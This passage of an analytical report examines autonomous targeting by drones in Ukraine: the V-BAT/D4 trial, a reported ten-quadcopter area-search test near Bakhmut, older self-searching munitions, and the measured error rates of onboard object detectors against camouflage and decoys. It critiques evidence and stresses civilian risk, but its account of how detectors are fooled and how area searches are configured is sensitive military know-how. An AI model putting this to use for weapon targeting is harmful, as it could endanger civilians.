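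| Who selects the object | People, if it is still there | People, if the software finds the right one | The drone |

Irani and Christ explain that the Tomahawk matched chosen scenes along its route to find its own position, and its inertial guidance then took it to the target's coordinates. It would have hit the same point even if someone had removed the target building. Even careful accounts can make this sound like a search for a particular object. The U.S. Naval Institute, for example, writes that the missile compared the target with a picture in its memory.

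The Ukrainian ministry describes drones that combine navigation with something close to area search. According to Euromaidan Press, an operator first flies the drone to a "designated target grid", and the onboard systems then take over navigation and targeting. These systems look for military equipment and automatically mark a valid target before the dive. The ministry doesn't mention a person approving the target, but it doesn't rule that out. Its statement is therefore good evidence that Ukraine wants drones to find targets at the end of a long flight, but it does little to show that they attack without approval.

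### The V-BAT and D4 trial

A trial in western Ukraine tested whether a strike drone could fly to a target chosen from earlier pictures. It used the American company Shield AI's V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that costs about a million dollars, and the D4, a cheap strike drone that Shield AI developed with the Ukrainian company Iron Belly. According to the Kyiv Independent, the V-BAT flew to a practice target, a civilian car, and returned with pictures of the route and of the car from every angle. The operators transferred these pictures to the D4, which used its own camera to follow them back to the car.

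Light rain started soon after the D4 took off. It blurred the camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not touch the controls, and the drone eventually corrected itself. Finally, it swooped over the car a few times instead of hitting it.

The trial showed that a cheap drone could recover from a long navigation error and still reach the right car. But this was a single flight, and the newspaper does not mention any similar cars nearby that could have confused the software. The practice car was also still there when the drone arrived, while a real target travelling at 50 km/h could have driven about 17 km in those 20 minutes. The operators could presumably have stepped in if the drone had flown towards a village. In an attack under jamming, they might have been unable to stop it, or might not have known where it was heading.

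The makers claim more than the trial showed. A Shield AI representative told Militarnyi (*Shield AI Together With Ukrainian Iron Belly Created Attack Drone*) that the D4 has a range of 100 km, needs neither satellite navigation nor a link, and locks onto its target from 5 to 10 km away. That is ten to twenty times the TFL-1's usual distance. With an ordinary camera that captures a 60-degree view in 1,920 pixels, a car 4.5 metres long would be less than two pixels wide at 5 km. Unless the D4 has a powerful zoom lens, it probably locks onto a larger target or the surroundings at that distance, and finds the car much later.

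The Kyiv Independent writes that this technology would effectively extend last-mile targeting to 100 km or more. That is a fair description of the drone's reach but misleading about human control, because a pilot using last-mile targeting sees the target live when locking on, while the D4's operators select the car from earlier pictures. Shield AI has since worked with the drone maker Destinus to demonstrate a strike that involves a person much closer to the end of the attack. UAS Vision's *Shield AI and Destinus Demonstrate Autonomous Strike and Teaming Capabilities* reports that the aircraft received target updates in flight and began its final manoeuvre on an operator's command.

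### From reaching an area to searching it

To search an area for targets, a drone that can fly there alone seems to need only permission and a software update that lets it recognize them. It can already navigate, and terminal homing can handle the final dive. CSIS found that some Ukrainian add-on modules already combine navigation with target recognition.

The anti-ship Tomahawk supports this argument, since it did something similar forty years ago. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* describes how the missile flew towards a ship's expected position, began a winding search pattern some distance away and locked onto what its radar detected. If a missile could do this with 1980s computers, a modern drone can carry out a crude search.

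However, the missile performed poorly in a simulation described in Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2*, a blog post that draws largely on a book by the naval analyst Norman Friedman. Of the 139 simulated missiles, 17 (12 percent) hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships and the remaining 61 apparently hit nothing. The Navy had wanted 90 percent to hit the intended ship.

If hitting any enemy ship counts as success, the success rate rises from 12 to 50 percent without any change to the missile, but it still hits the same eight neutral ships. An army that lets a drone attack any enemy truck in an area broadens the definition of success in the same way. The drone will find more acceptable targets, but this does nothing to protect civilian trucks.

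A simulation of radar missiles at sea cannot predict the error rate of a camera drone over land. Today's recognition software is far better, but land is also more cluttered than the sea, with wrecks, decoys and civilian vehicles. The Navy's main remedy is still relevant. It combined data from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders to track all the traffic on the ocean, then planned each missile's flight so that it was likely to detect the enemy ship and no merchant ships. Better recognition software on board the missile would not have replaced this outside information about other ships in the area.

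Searching also uses fuel, so a drone that can only just reach an area has none left to search it. According to Naval Gazing, the anti-ship Tomahawk could fly 450 nautical miles, but the need to search reduced its effective range to about 250.

Navigation errors also cause more trouble in a search. If a commander allows a search in a square 2 km wide and the drone's estimate of its position is off by 1 km to the east or west, half the ground it searches will lie outside the square. Visual navigation works best over towns, where the most civilians are, and worst over empty steppe. The limits that people set are therefore least reliable over steppe, where area search would otherwise be easiest to justify.

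Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told the Kyiv Independent in 2025 that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations, but that "massive deployment" was nowhere in sight. So the claim that only software and permission are missing is roughly true of a demonstration, but regular use also needs spare range, accurate navigation and recent information about who is in the area.

The same newspaper saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its deep-strike drones select their own targets, because they spend too long over Russian cities. The defence ministry's description of onboard targeting in 2026 covered shorter-range strikes on military supplies and equipment, up to 200 km behind the front. Ukraine could let drones search for targets within that range while still requiring a person to choose every target deeper inside Russia.

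## Searching a set area, and the Ukrainian test reported in 2026

In area search, people make all their decisions before launch. They set where and for how long the drone may search, which classes of target it may attack, the confidence level the software must reach, and what the drone does if it finds nothing.

The search box is the area where the drone looks for targets. Whoever draws it needs to know who is inside, because nobody will check again before the attack. A time limit also matters, because a field that held only soldiers at noon may have a farmer in it by two. A small quadcopter's battery usually runs out in well under an hour, but a larger drone could still be searching long after the information used to draw the box is out of date.

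The target classes can be as narrow as tanks or as wide as any vehicle or any person. Recognition software scores how well each object fits a class, and people decide in advance how high the score must be before a drone attacks. As an invented example, suppose a box contains ten army trucks and ten civilian vans. With a strict threshold, the software might accept five trucks and one van, so one attack in six would be a mistake. With a looser threshold, it might accept nine trucks and four vans, and almost a third of the attacks would be mistakes. If the army trucks had left an hour earlier, the software would still accept one van even with the strict threshold, and the only attack would be a mistake. The threshold therefore cannot replace recent information about who is in the box.

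If the drone finds nothing, it might return, land, destroy itself or dive on coordinates people chose beforehand. Small drones often lack the battery power to return, and one that lands with its explosive charge intact endangers whoever finds it. A commander who dislikes wasting drones may also be tempted to let them attack on a lower recognition score.

The drone then selects which object to attack, when, and from where. It may attack the first object that scores high enough, so if two trucks are in the box, it may hit the one closer to the side it entered from. A pilot who sees an ambulance stop beside a truck can wait a minute, but the drone dives as soon as the truck's score is high enough. The direction of the dive affects which houses are at risk if the drone misses. Pilots often make these choices without thinking of them as separate decisions.

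According to Smith in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, the only decision left to the human is that anything the machine identifies inside the set area may be attacked. People disagree about whether this counts as choosing a target, but it is clearly a different decision from choosing a particular truck.

### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

The best-known claim that drones have killed soldiers in this way appeared on 10 June 2026 in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). It came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a former professional gamer and games entrepreneur who co-owns the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He spoke to the magazine's reporter, Matthew Sparkes, at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy hosted in London.

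In Kokhanovskyy's account, a Ukrainian military unit programmed ten quadcopters to fly 3 to 5 kilometres to a section of the front. The flight took about ten minutes. The drones then switched to "Terminator mode" and searched for targets. They sent back no video, and nobody could call them off. Pilots later flew other drones over the area to see what had happened and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

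The table compares this account with the five things that people fix before an area search.

| Fixed before launch | Kokhanovskyy's account | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A "particular area" 3–5 km away | The size and edges of the box |
| Time | About ten minutes to get there | How long the search could last |
| Target classes | "Everything" the drones found | The classes on the software's list |
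| Certainty | No details | The score needed for an attack |
| If nothing is found | No details | What happened to drones that found nothing |

The software must have had some way of picking out people and vehicles, because a drone that attacked literally "everything" it saw would also attack trees. But nothing in the account suggests that it distinguished soldiers from other people. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor of digital ethics and defence technologies at Oxford, called such systems "fully indiscriminate" in France 24's *'Civilians will be put in harm's way' expert warns* (2026). She said they would either be unable to distinguish a combatant from a child or not have been designed to.

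The quadcopters flew slowly, covering 3 to 5 kilometres in ten minutes, an average of 18 to 30 kilometres an hour. A drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour would have covered 12 kilometres in that time. The quadcopters may have been heavily loaded, or the ten-minute figure may be imprecise. At least ten minutes passed between the last human decision and the start of the search, long enough for a person to walk about 800 metres.

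The distance gives a rough idea of where the box was. In Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 27, 2025* (2025), a Ukrainian drone soldier, probably serving near Chasiv Yar, says the contested ground was about 500 metres to 2 kilometres deep in 2024. If the launch crew was 1 to 2 kilometres behind its own forward troops, a flight of 3 to 5 kilometres could have ended anywhere from the contested ground to 3.5 kilometres behind the first Russian positions. A box behind the Russian positions would have been much safer for Ukrainian soldiers than one on contested ground, where both sides send patrols. The truck makes a box behind the Russian positions a little more likely, since vehicles rarely survive long on contested ground.

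Another Ukrainian expert, the flight instructor Roman Svitan, describes the mode differently in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*. He says "Terminator" is software that takes over when a drone loses communication, well past the point where it has enough energy to fly home.

This difference matters for human control because people decide where the search begins in Kokhanovskyy's version, while in Svitan's it begins wherever the link fails. A Russian jammer could therefore trigger the search at a place no Ukrainian commander chose. A box could still keep the drone from attacking outside certain limits, but Svitan does not mention one. He may also be describing a later or different product with the same name.

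### What supports the claim

In August 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* called Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that soldiers had died in this way. The many news stories about the test all retell the same interview.

Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication* reports that Kokhanovskyy acknowledged he was not at the test. His connection to it is also unclear. Tom's Hardware calls him a drone maker and technology supplier, and Niles writes in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that the aircraft were his. But PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports that his current company did not take part, although he had first-hand information about the project. These accounts would agree if he supplied the technology through an earlier business. He might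 then know well how the drones worked, but he would still have learned what they hit from the unit.

Details have also changed in the retelling. He referred to a "couple of soldiers," but Niles reports two dead soldiers and dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* reports several, though neither adds a new witness.

PCWPlus reports that the pilots found dead Russian soldiers after the test and inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them. But artillery and piloted drones were also killing soldiers in the area throughout this period. To rule out those causes, the pilots would need pictures of the same ground from shortly before the test or damage that clearly came from the quadcopters, and Kokhanovskyy mentioned neither.

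No video of the attack is public. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that attacks without a data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, so missing footage from the ten quadcopters does not count against the story. This does not apply to the inspection flights, because pilots steered those drones by camera, and their pictures could at least show the bodies and the truck. No one has produced wreckage either. After the Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, specialists examined the remains of the drone, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

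Niles reports that Ukrainian military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions about the test. Their silence is weak evidence either way. Officials would have reason to keep quiet about a real test, because Ukraine's stated position is that people make the final decision. They also might not bother to deny a false story that makes Ukrainian drones sound formidable.

Kokhanovskyy also has a stake in the subject. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), he wants Ukraine to relax its rules, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that need a human only at the last step. A report that full autonomy has already worked could help him with both. But he also told the magazine, "We tried it. It was a test. We never implemented it more widely." He reported only three hits from ten drones, and he would probably have claimed more if he were inventing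 a success.

### Two possible dates

The interview took place in June 2026, so "two years ago" points to mid-2024, a date Small Wars Journal accepts. But Glavnoe.in.ua reports that the unit ran the trial near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar "during counteroffensive operations". Ukraine's major counteroffensive, which included attacks around Bakhmut, was in the summer and autumn of 2023. By mid-2024 Russia was attacking there, and its troops were fighting their way into Chasiv Yar.

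He may have rounded almost three years down to two, or he may have meant a small local counterattack in 2024. The place names fit both 2023 and 2024. Chasiv Yar lies about 10 kilometres west of Bakhmut, so Ukrainian crews could have launched from near Chasiv Yar in 2023 and fought in the town a year later.

The test is more plausible if it took place in mid-2024 than in the summer of 2023. The Institute for the Study of War dates the first Ukrainian demonstrations of machine vision to March 2024, so a working area search in the summer of 2023 would have been remarkably early. Machine vision was still unreliable in mid-2024, and in 2025 Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told WhoWhatWhy that his company was still testing drones that take off, identify targets and pursue them autonomously.

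Someone else could still have run an earlier trial, because a unit that expects to lose all ten drones can use much less reliable software than a company that sells thousands. The trial probably took place in some form, since Ukrainian engineers could do each part of it by 2024 and Kokhanovskyy had little reason to make up such a limited result. The claim that the drones themselves chose and killed two soldiers is much less certain, because it depends on what unnamed pilots saw afterwards and how they interpreted it.

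### Why the unit may have stopped at one test

According to dev.ua, Kokhanovskyy says the project has not advanced because of "existing limitations". He seems to mean legal limits, since the article has just described a government ban on using AI for the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel. UNITED24 Media describes a broader rule, under which the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets.

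If the ban covers only attacks on people, it cannot fully explain why the project stopped, because developers could have continued with a version that searched for and attacked trucks. It is also unclear whether either rule existed at the time of the test. If one did, the unit either had an exemption or broke the rule. If the rule came later, the test might have been one of the reasons for it, but nobody has reported such a link.

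An academic quoted by Tom's Hardware concluded instead that the test must have shown people in the loop to be more effective. The published result comes from too few drones to support this. If three drones each hit one target, the success rate was 30 percent, but with only ten drones the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). That range includes the success rates that operators gave CSIS for both ordinary and highly skilled FPV pilots.

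The ten drones also had different chances from piloted ones. If only three targets were in the box, the drones found all of them. They apparently had no link to each other, so several might have attacked the same truck, whereas a pilot who sees that a truck is already burning can look for another target. The unit's commanders, who would know more about this than outsiders, may well have found the result disappointing.

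PCWPlus suggests technical limits, concerns about humanitarian law and the difficulty of telling the enemy from civilians or a unit's own troops. The risk of hitting their own troops would worry commanders regardless of the law. In 2023 and 2024, positions around Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar could change hands within a day, so a search area set in the morning might contain Ukrainian infantry by the afternoon.

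Fibre-optic drones may also have made the project less attractive, because units could use them to avoid Russian jamming without accepting the risks of area search.

Other units may also have run similar tests. Niles writes only that Kokhanovskyy's company did not repeat the trial, and he is unlikely to know about every experiment along the front. Tom's Hardware considers it likely that others have let AI drones kill soldiers, but this is a guess. CSIS still described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and said human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack.

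The unit's reasons were probably practical as well as legal. A ban alone would not explain why nobody seems to have pursued a version that attacked only vehicles. But a poor result was probably not the only reason either, since Kokhanovskyy still wants the rules changed.

### Weapons that already search by themselves

Weapons that find their own targets are much older than this war. Besides the anti-ship Tomahawk, the best-known example is the Harpy, a loitering munition that Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Its crew chooses an area and the kinds of radar signal to look for. The Harpy can then circle for more than two hours, and it dives if a matching radar switches on. The crew may launch it without knowing where the radar is or whether there is one.

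The British Brimstone missile searches for vehicles. Before launch, its crew can set an area outside which it ignores possible targets. Inside that area, the missile compares radar echoes with stored patterns of armoured vehicles and ignores objects such as cars and buses. If it finds no match, it destroys itself. Brimstone crews therefore already chose where to search, what type of target to attack and what the missile should do if it found none, which are most of the decisions people make for a drone's area search.

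British forces could not use this version in Afghanistan, where enemy fighters and civilians drove the same kinds of vehicle, because their rules required a person to choose each target. In 2008 the Royal Air Force therefore introduced a version that kept the same ability to search but could also follow a laser beam pointed at the target.

Some artillery shells search on a smaller scale. The German SMArt 155 releases two small bombs that spin as they fall and scan the ground for the heat and radar signature of armoured vehicles. Each scans a patch roughly 200 metres across for several seconds. Germany began supplying these shells to Ukraine in 2022, and Britain sent Brimstones the same year. Ukraine therefore had weapons that could select a vehicle without a person's approval at least a year before Kokhanovskyy's test.

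That makes his story less of a break with the past than the headlines suggest. But gunners usually fire SMArt at vehicles that someone has just seen, and the shell cannot fly elsewhere to look for others. The quadcopters reportedly flew for ten minutes before they began to search. Another difference is that they were looking for people.

### A camera picture as the cue

A military radar's signal is unusually good evidence of what produced it, because civilians do not operate air-defence radars and software can distinguish many types of radar by their signals. The Harpy is therefore unlikely to mistake an ambulance for a radar. But it can still attack a friendly radar of the same type as its target, and it cannot detect an ambulance parked beside the radar it is attacking.

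A person in a camera picture could be a soldier, a medic or a villager. The picture contains more information than a radar signal, perhaps including a stretcher or a white flag. Software could in principle use these details to hold back an attack, which a Harpy cannot do. But the software would first have to recognise them, and in 2025 nobody had found a reliable way for onboard software to tell a soldier from a civilian.

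People under attack can also do less to protect themselves than a radar crew can. The crew can switch off its transmitter, and the Harpy may lose its cue, but a soldier who wants to surrender still looks like a person. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who saw only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until the moment of surrender. A pilot watching through a drone's camera can see raised hands and break off. If a drone without a link reaches the soldier first, no pilot can see him surrender and stop the attack.

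Smith argues that geography can make up for part of this. On an emptied stretch of the front, a commander can more easily assume that anyone who moves is an enemy, so the software has fewer distinctions to make. This is the best argument for area search against people, and it probably explains why a unit would try it near Bakhmut and not over a city. But even a front without civilians has wounded soldiers and medics, whom the law protects. The area was also not completely empty, since several hundred civilians were still living in Chasiv Yar in the spring of 2024, according to regional officials.

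Kokhanovskyy's drones may not have been the first to use a camera to find and attack people. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 quadcopters programmed to attack without a data link. The panel did not say whether the drones had killed anyone in that mode. Reports from 2023 described Ukrainian drones that found and attacked targets without human help, but dev.ua notes that those attacks were on vehicles, not infantry. Kokhanovskyy, a named source in Ukraine's drone industry, added a specific claim that soldiers had died.

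Some proposals for new law treat people differently from other targets. The ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the Red Cross committee's law and policy blog, argues for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limit the rest. Such a treaty would limit the Harpy and ban a quadcopter that searches for infantry. A drone that searches for trucks would be harder to classify, because its target class is an object but the truck usually has a driver. Software that can recognise the truck may be unable to tell whether the driver is a soldier.

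## Recognising targets on board

A drone recognises a truck using software called an object detector. The detector processes frames from the drone's camera one at a time, a fraction of a second apart, and returns a list of the objects it finds in each. Each entry has a box around the object, a class such as "truck" or "person", and a score, usually from 0 to 1, for how well the object fits the class.

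A detector works only from appearance. It may correctly identify a tank as a T-72, but this does not show whose tank it is, because both armies use T-72s. An image also may not show which side a person is on, or whether they are wounded, surrendering or a civilian. Developers could train a detector to recognise people with raised hands, but this would not protect a soldier too badly wounded to raise them.

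A detector is also limited to the classes it was trained to recognise. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained a detector on drone pictures with seven classes, including "soldier" and "vehicle" but no class for civilians. If a farmer appears in the picture, such a detector can report a soldier, another military class or nothing.

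A civilian class would help only if the camera image showed the difference between civilians and soldiers. At 100 metres, a camera that spreads a 60-degree view over 1,920 pixels shows a standing person about 30 pixels tall. Soldiers on both sides have worn coloured tape to recognise one another, but a strip 10 centimetres wide would cover less than two pixels. On a thermal camera with the same view and 640 pixels across, the whole person would be about 10 pixels tall. The image becomes more detailed as the drone gets closer, but at 20 metres a second the drone covers the last 100 metres in five seconds.

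In June 2025, Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* judged that software can readily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, because little else looks like them. But both armies also move soldiers in civilian vehicles, which would be very hard for a drone to identify as military unless it detected people in uniform getting in.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises international humanitarian law as requiring every attack to distinguish military objectives from civilians. *Warfare* (2026) applies this requirement to the machine itself, which would have to understand the context well enough to tell combatants from civilians. A detector that returns only bounding boxes, class labels and confidence scores cannot do this, so the distinction has to come from another source, such as a pilot or recent information about who is in the area.

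### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A missed target is a real target that the software does not report. A false alarm is a report of a target that is not there, such as a box marked "army truck" around a delivery van. The threshold is the lowest score at which the software reports a target.

Three percentages describe how well the software recognises targets. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real targets that the software reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that it reports as targets. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct. The table gives all three for the invented search box from the previous section, which contains ten army trucks and ten civilian vans.

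| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Army trucks reported | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Civilian vans reported | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 83% | 69% |

Both columns describe the same software, with only the threshold changed. A program that reported every object as a target would detect 100 percent of the real targets, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate or a precision figure.

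Shuvo and colleagues tested a detector on one set of pictures and found that a quarter of its reports were wrong (75 percent precision) and that it missed more than a third of the targets (a 62 percent detection rate). They call the pictures thermal but made them by recolouring ordinary photographs, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform with a real heat camera.

Lowering the threshold cannot catch every target, because some score close to zero. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested software for detecting flying drones in real thermal images. Even with a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed more than half of the drones.

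### What the 70 percent figure leaves out

The most prominent figure from this war comes from Ukraine's defence ministry, which says that a detector trained on 5 million labelled frames from its Avengers Labs platform finds 70 percent of "all enemy targets". The platform lets companies train recognition software on battlefield pictures, most of which come from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' digital system for following the battle. In the same release, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the ministry says the detector processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, dates the release to 10 August 2026.

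Another ministry page, *Smart weapons*, gives the same 70 percent for enemy equipment only, and adds that the system takes 2.2 seconds to detect each piece. If the 70 percent covers only equipment, the rate for infantry could be far lower, because people are much smaller in the picture than tanks.

Neither page gives a false-alarm rate or explains what the 70 percent is a share of. If analysts compared the software's reports with the vehicles people had found in the same video, a tank that nobody noticed would not count as a miss. The 70 percent could also be an average of a very high rate for tanks in open fields and a low rate for guns under trees.

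The figure is for video that drones send back to DELTA, so it cannot be assumed to apply to a small computer on a strike drone. The onboard computer is probably weaker, although it may get a cleaner picture because the video has not passed through a radio link. Speed also matters more on board, since a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 44 metres in 2.2 seconds.

The 5 million training frames may show far fewer than 5 million different scenes. At 25 frames a second, they would amount to only about 56 hours of continuous video. Neighbouring frames are often almost identical, so Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, kept only every tenth frame of one set of drone pictures. Raw footage is much more plentiful. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports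 that the company Enabled Intelligence will train AI on 500,000 hours of it, or about 45 billion frames at the same rate. Labelled pictures are scarcer, which helps explain why the UK government, in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*, advertised Britain as the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs.

In *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, the ministry gave a count of detections instead of a rate, and did not report how many of the 12,000 were wrong. One tank filmed by three drones might also be counted three times.

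When the software only marks video in DELTA, a person can look at a false alarm and ignore it. The August release lists area search as one of two common uses for models trained on the Avengers pictures. In area search, an unmanned system enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If that logic allows an attack without approval, a false alarm can lead to an attack on whatever the software mistook for a target. The release lists infantry among the targets in the training pictures but does not mention civilians, though the list may be incomplete.

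### The same detector in different places

Suppose a drone searches an area with 2 military and 20 civilian vehicles, and its software detects 70 percent of military vehicles. The ministry has not published a false-alarm rate, so this example assumes that the software mistakes 5 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. On average, the software would correctly report 2 × 0.70 = 1.4 military vehicles and wrongly report 20 × 0.05 = 1.0 civilian vehicles as military. About 58 percent of its reports (1.4 of 2.4) would be correct.

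Civilian vehicles outnumber military ones ten to one, so software with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has many chances to mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. If its errors are independent, it will do so at least once in 64 percent of searches that cover 20 civilian vehicles.

| Area | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | True reports | False reports | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
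| Emptied ground | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 100% |
| Villages behind the front | 2 | 20 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 58% |
| Town | 2 | 200 | 1.4 | 10 | 12% |

On ground emptied of civilians, every report is right, but only because there are no civilians there. The software is no better than before and still misses an average of 0.6 of the two military vehicles. This supports Smith's argument about emptied ground, but a precision figure measured there would be badly misleading if applied to a town.

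Cutting the software's false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would raise precision in the town from 12 to 41 percent, which is still lower than the original software achieves among the villages. A commander gains more from current information that an area contains no civilian vehicles than from software that produces four-fifths fewer false alarms.

The sky over Ukraine, like the emptied ground, has few civilians in it, because civil aircraft have not flown there since February 2022. Drones that hunt other drones can therefore tolerate a false-alarm rate that would be dangerous over a road. According to the ministry's *Smart weapons*, more than 100 companies train software in Brave1 Dataroom, another Ukrainian data platform, which concentrates on intercepting aerial targets. Its pictures, some of them thermal, cover different weather and times of day. Good results on aerial targets would be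 weak evidence that software can tell an army truck from a civilian one.

### Camouflage, heat and unfamiliar ground

Researchers usually grade detectors by mean average precision, or mAP, on which a perfect detector scores 100. The measure combines misses, false alarms and the accuracy of the boxes drawn around targets, across many thresholds, so a score of 50 does not mean that the software found half the targets. A detector may also lose points for a box that leaves out a tank's gun barrel, even though a soldier would count the tank as found.

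*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) measured how camouflage affects object detection. The team trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles in 15 classes, then tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. The detector's score fell from 86.6 to 56.8. Branches and leaves lowered it most, followed by nets. When the team used image-editing software to add camouflage to some of the training photographs, the score recovered to 69.9.

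The test photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles remained easy to see. The detector's main error was confusing one type of vehicle with another, such as a tank with a self-propelled gun. This might not matter to an army that would attack either. A vehicle seen from a drone looks smaller, and camouflage may hide it completely, so the test probably understates how many vehicles the software would miss.

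The same Dutch research institute, TNO, also tested detectors on thermal pictures taken from drones. Eker and colleagues trained a detector on three collections of these pictures. It scored 63.3 on new pictures from the same collections, 50.8 on a similar collection it had not been trained on, and 25.6 on another new collection, filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up. Most of the training pictures were taken from around 80 to 120 metres. The detector had only one class, "vehicle", and no one was trying to hide the vehicles. The change in height and viewing angle apparently caused much of the drop, and both also change when a strike drone dives.

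Adding real thermal pictures from the two unfamiliar collections to the training data raised the scores to 67.5 and 52.3. Ordinary colour pictures are a poorer substitute, and *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging* (2025) also found that software trained on visible-light pictures performs worse on thermal ones. Many thermal cameras also adjust their contrast automatically, and *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* reports that such a change could make the software suddenly lose a target and fail to find it again.

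In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) asked how well an army could detect and recognise targets using publicly available software and no military training images. They tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames from France and Norway, which included tanks, cars and people, some partly behind trees. All did poorly on small objects seen from the air, and none scored above 10 on objects smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels. This was despite the detectors only having to sort objects into people and vehicles, without distinguishing a tank from a bus.

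Ukrainian drones may perform better than this, because Ukrainian developers have millions of labelled frames from the war, and the study concludes that training on military pictures remains crucial. The study's aerial pictures also all came from a single French site. Together, the study and the TNO tests are good evidence that a detector's results depend heavily on how closely its training pictures resemble the place where it flies. A unit that moves from summer fields to a snow-covered town would need to test its detector again before relying on the old error rates.

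### Decoys and mannequins

Software can correctly recognise the shape of a tank when the object is only an inflatable decoy. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) describes inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems, some of them from China. Brüggmann's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) reports that China is supplying more and more of these. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes a more careful method, with soldiers placing a dummy weapon in plain view near well-hidden real ones.

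Hiding real tanks under nets and leaving decoys in the open exploits the way detectors score objects. Suppose two real tanks are hidden near four inflatable ones. If the software detects 35 percent of the hidden tanks and 70 percent of the decoys, it will detect 0.7 real tanks and 2.8 decoys on average. Only one detection in five will be a real tank, even on ground with no civilians. A drone that attacks the highest-scoring object first will probably hit a decoy.

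New paint can have a similar effect to a net. A source in Radio Svoboda's report on Russian "zebra" camouflage says a drone will be less effective if the pattern is missing from its database. The results of Stein and colleagues fit this claim, and also suggest that the advantage may shrink once developers add the pattern to their training pictures.

In November 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that Russian troops had set up false firing positions with mannequins to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision. Miller (2026) also described the mannequins in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*. The mannequins are weak evidence that Ukrainian drones attack people without approval, because a mannequin can fool a pilot too. Armies have also used deception against people since long before machine vision existed. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous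 Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk because Russian forces were listening.

Most decoys waste a drone without hurting anyone, but the response to them could be more dangerous. Developers might train software to ignore figures that are cold or motionless. This would filter out simple mannequins and leave warm, moving figures as possible targets, including wounded soldiers crawling towards shelter.

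### Software and tired pilots

A fair comparison between onboard recognition and pilots has to include the mistakes pilots make. CSIS argues that onboard recognition eases the burden on front-line personnel. The ministry says its Avengers software reduces errors caused by fatigue, but its release on the 12,000 weekly detections includes no data to support this.

The argument is plausible because software examines every frame in the same way after ten hours as at the start, while a pilot at the end of a night shift may miss a vehicle on the screen. Software also does not attack out of fear or anger. When developers find that it confuses a type of van with an army truck, they can correct the error on every drone that receives the update.

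Until then, however, every drone with that software may repeat the error, whereas a confused pilot affects only one crew's missions. Pilots also use information that a detector lacks, such as a radio warning that medics are on the road. The Ukrainian officer found that sharp-eyed pilots saw targets that AI-assisted drones missed, but the result could be different for exhausted pilots.

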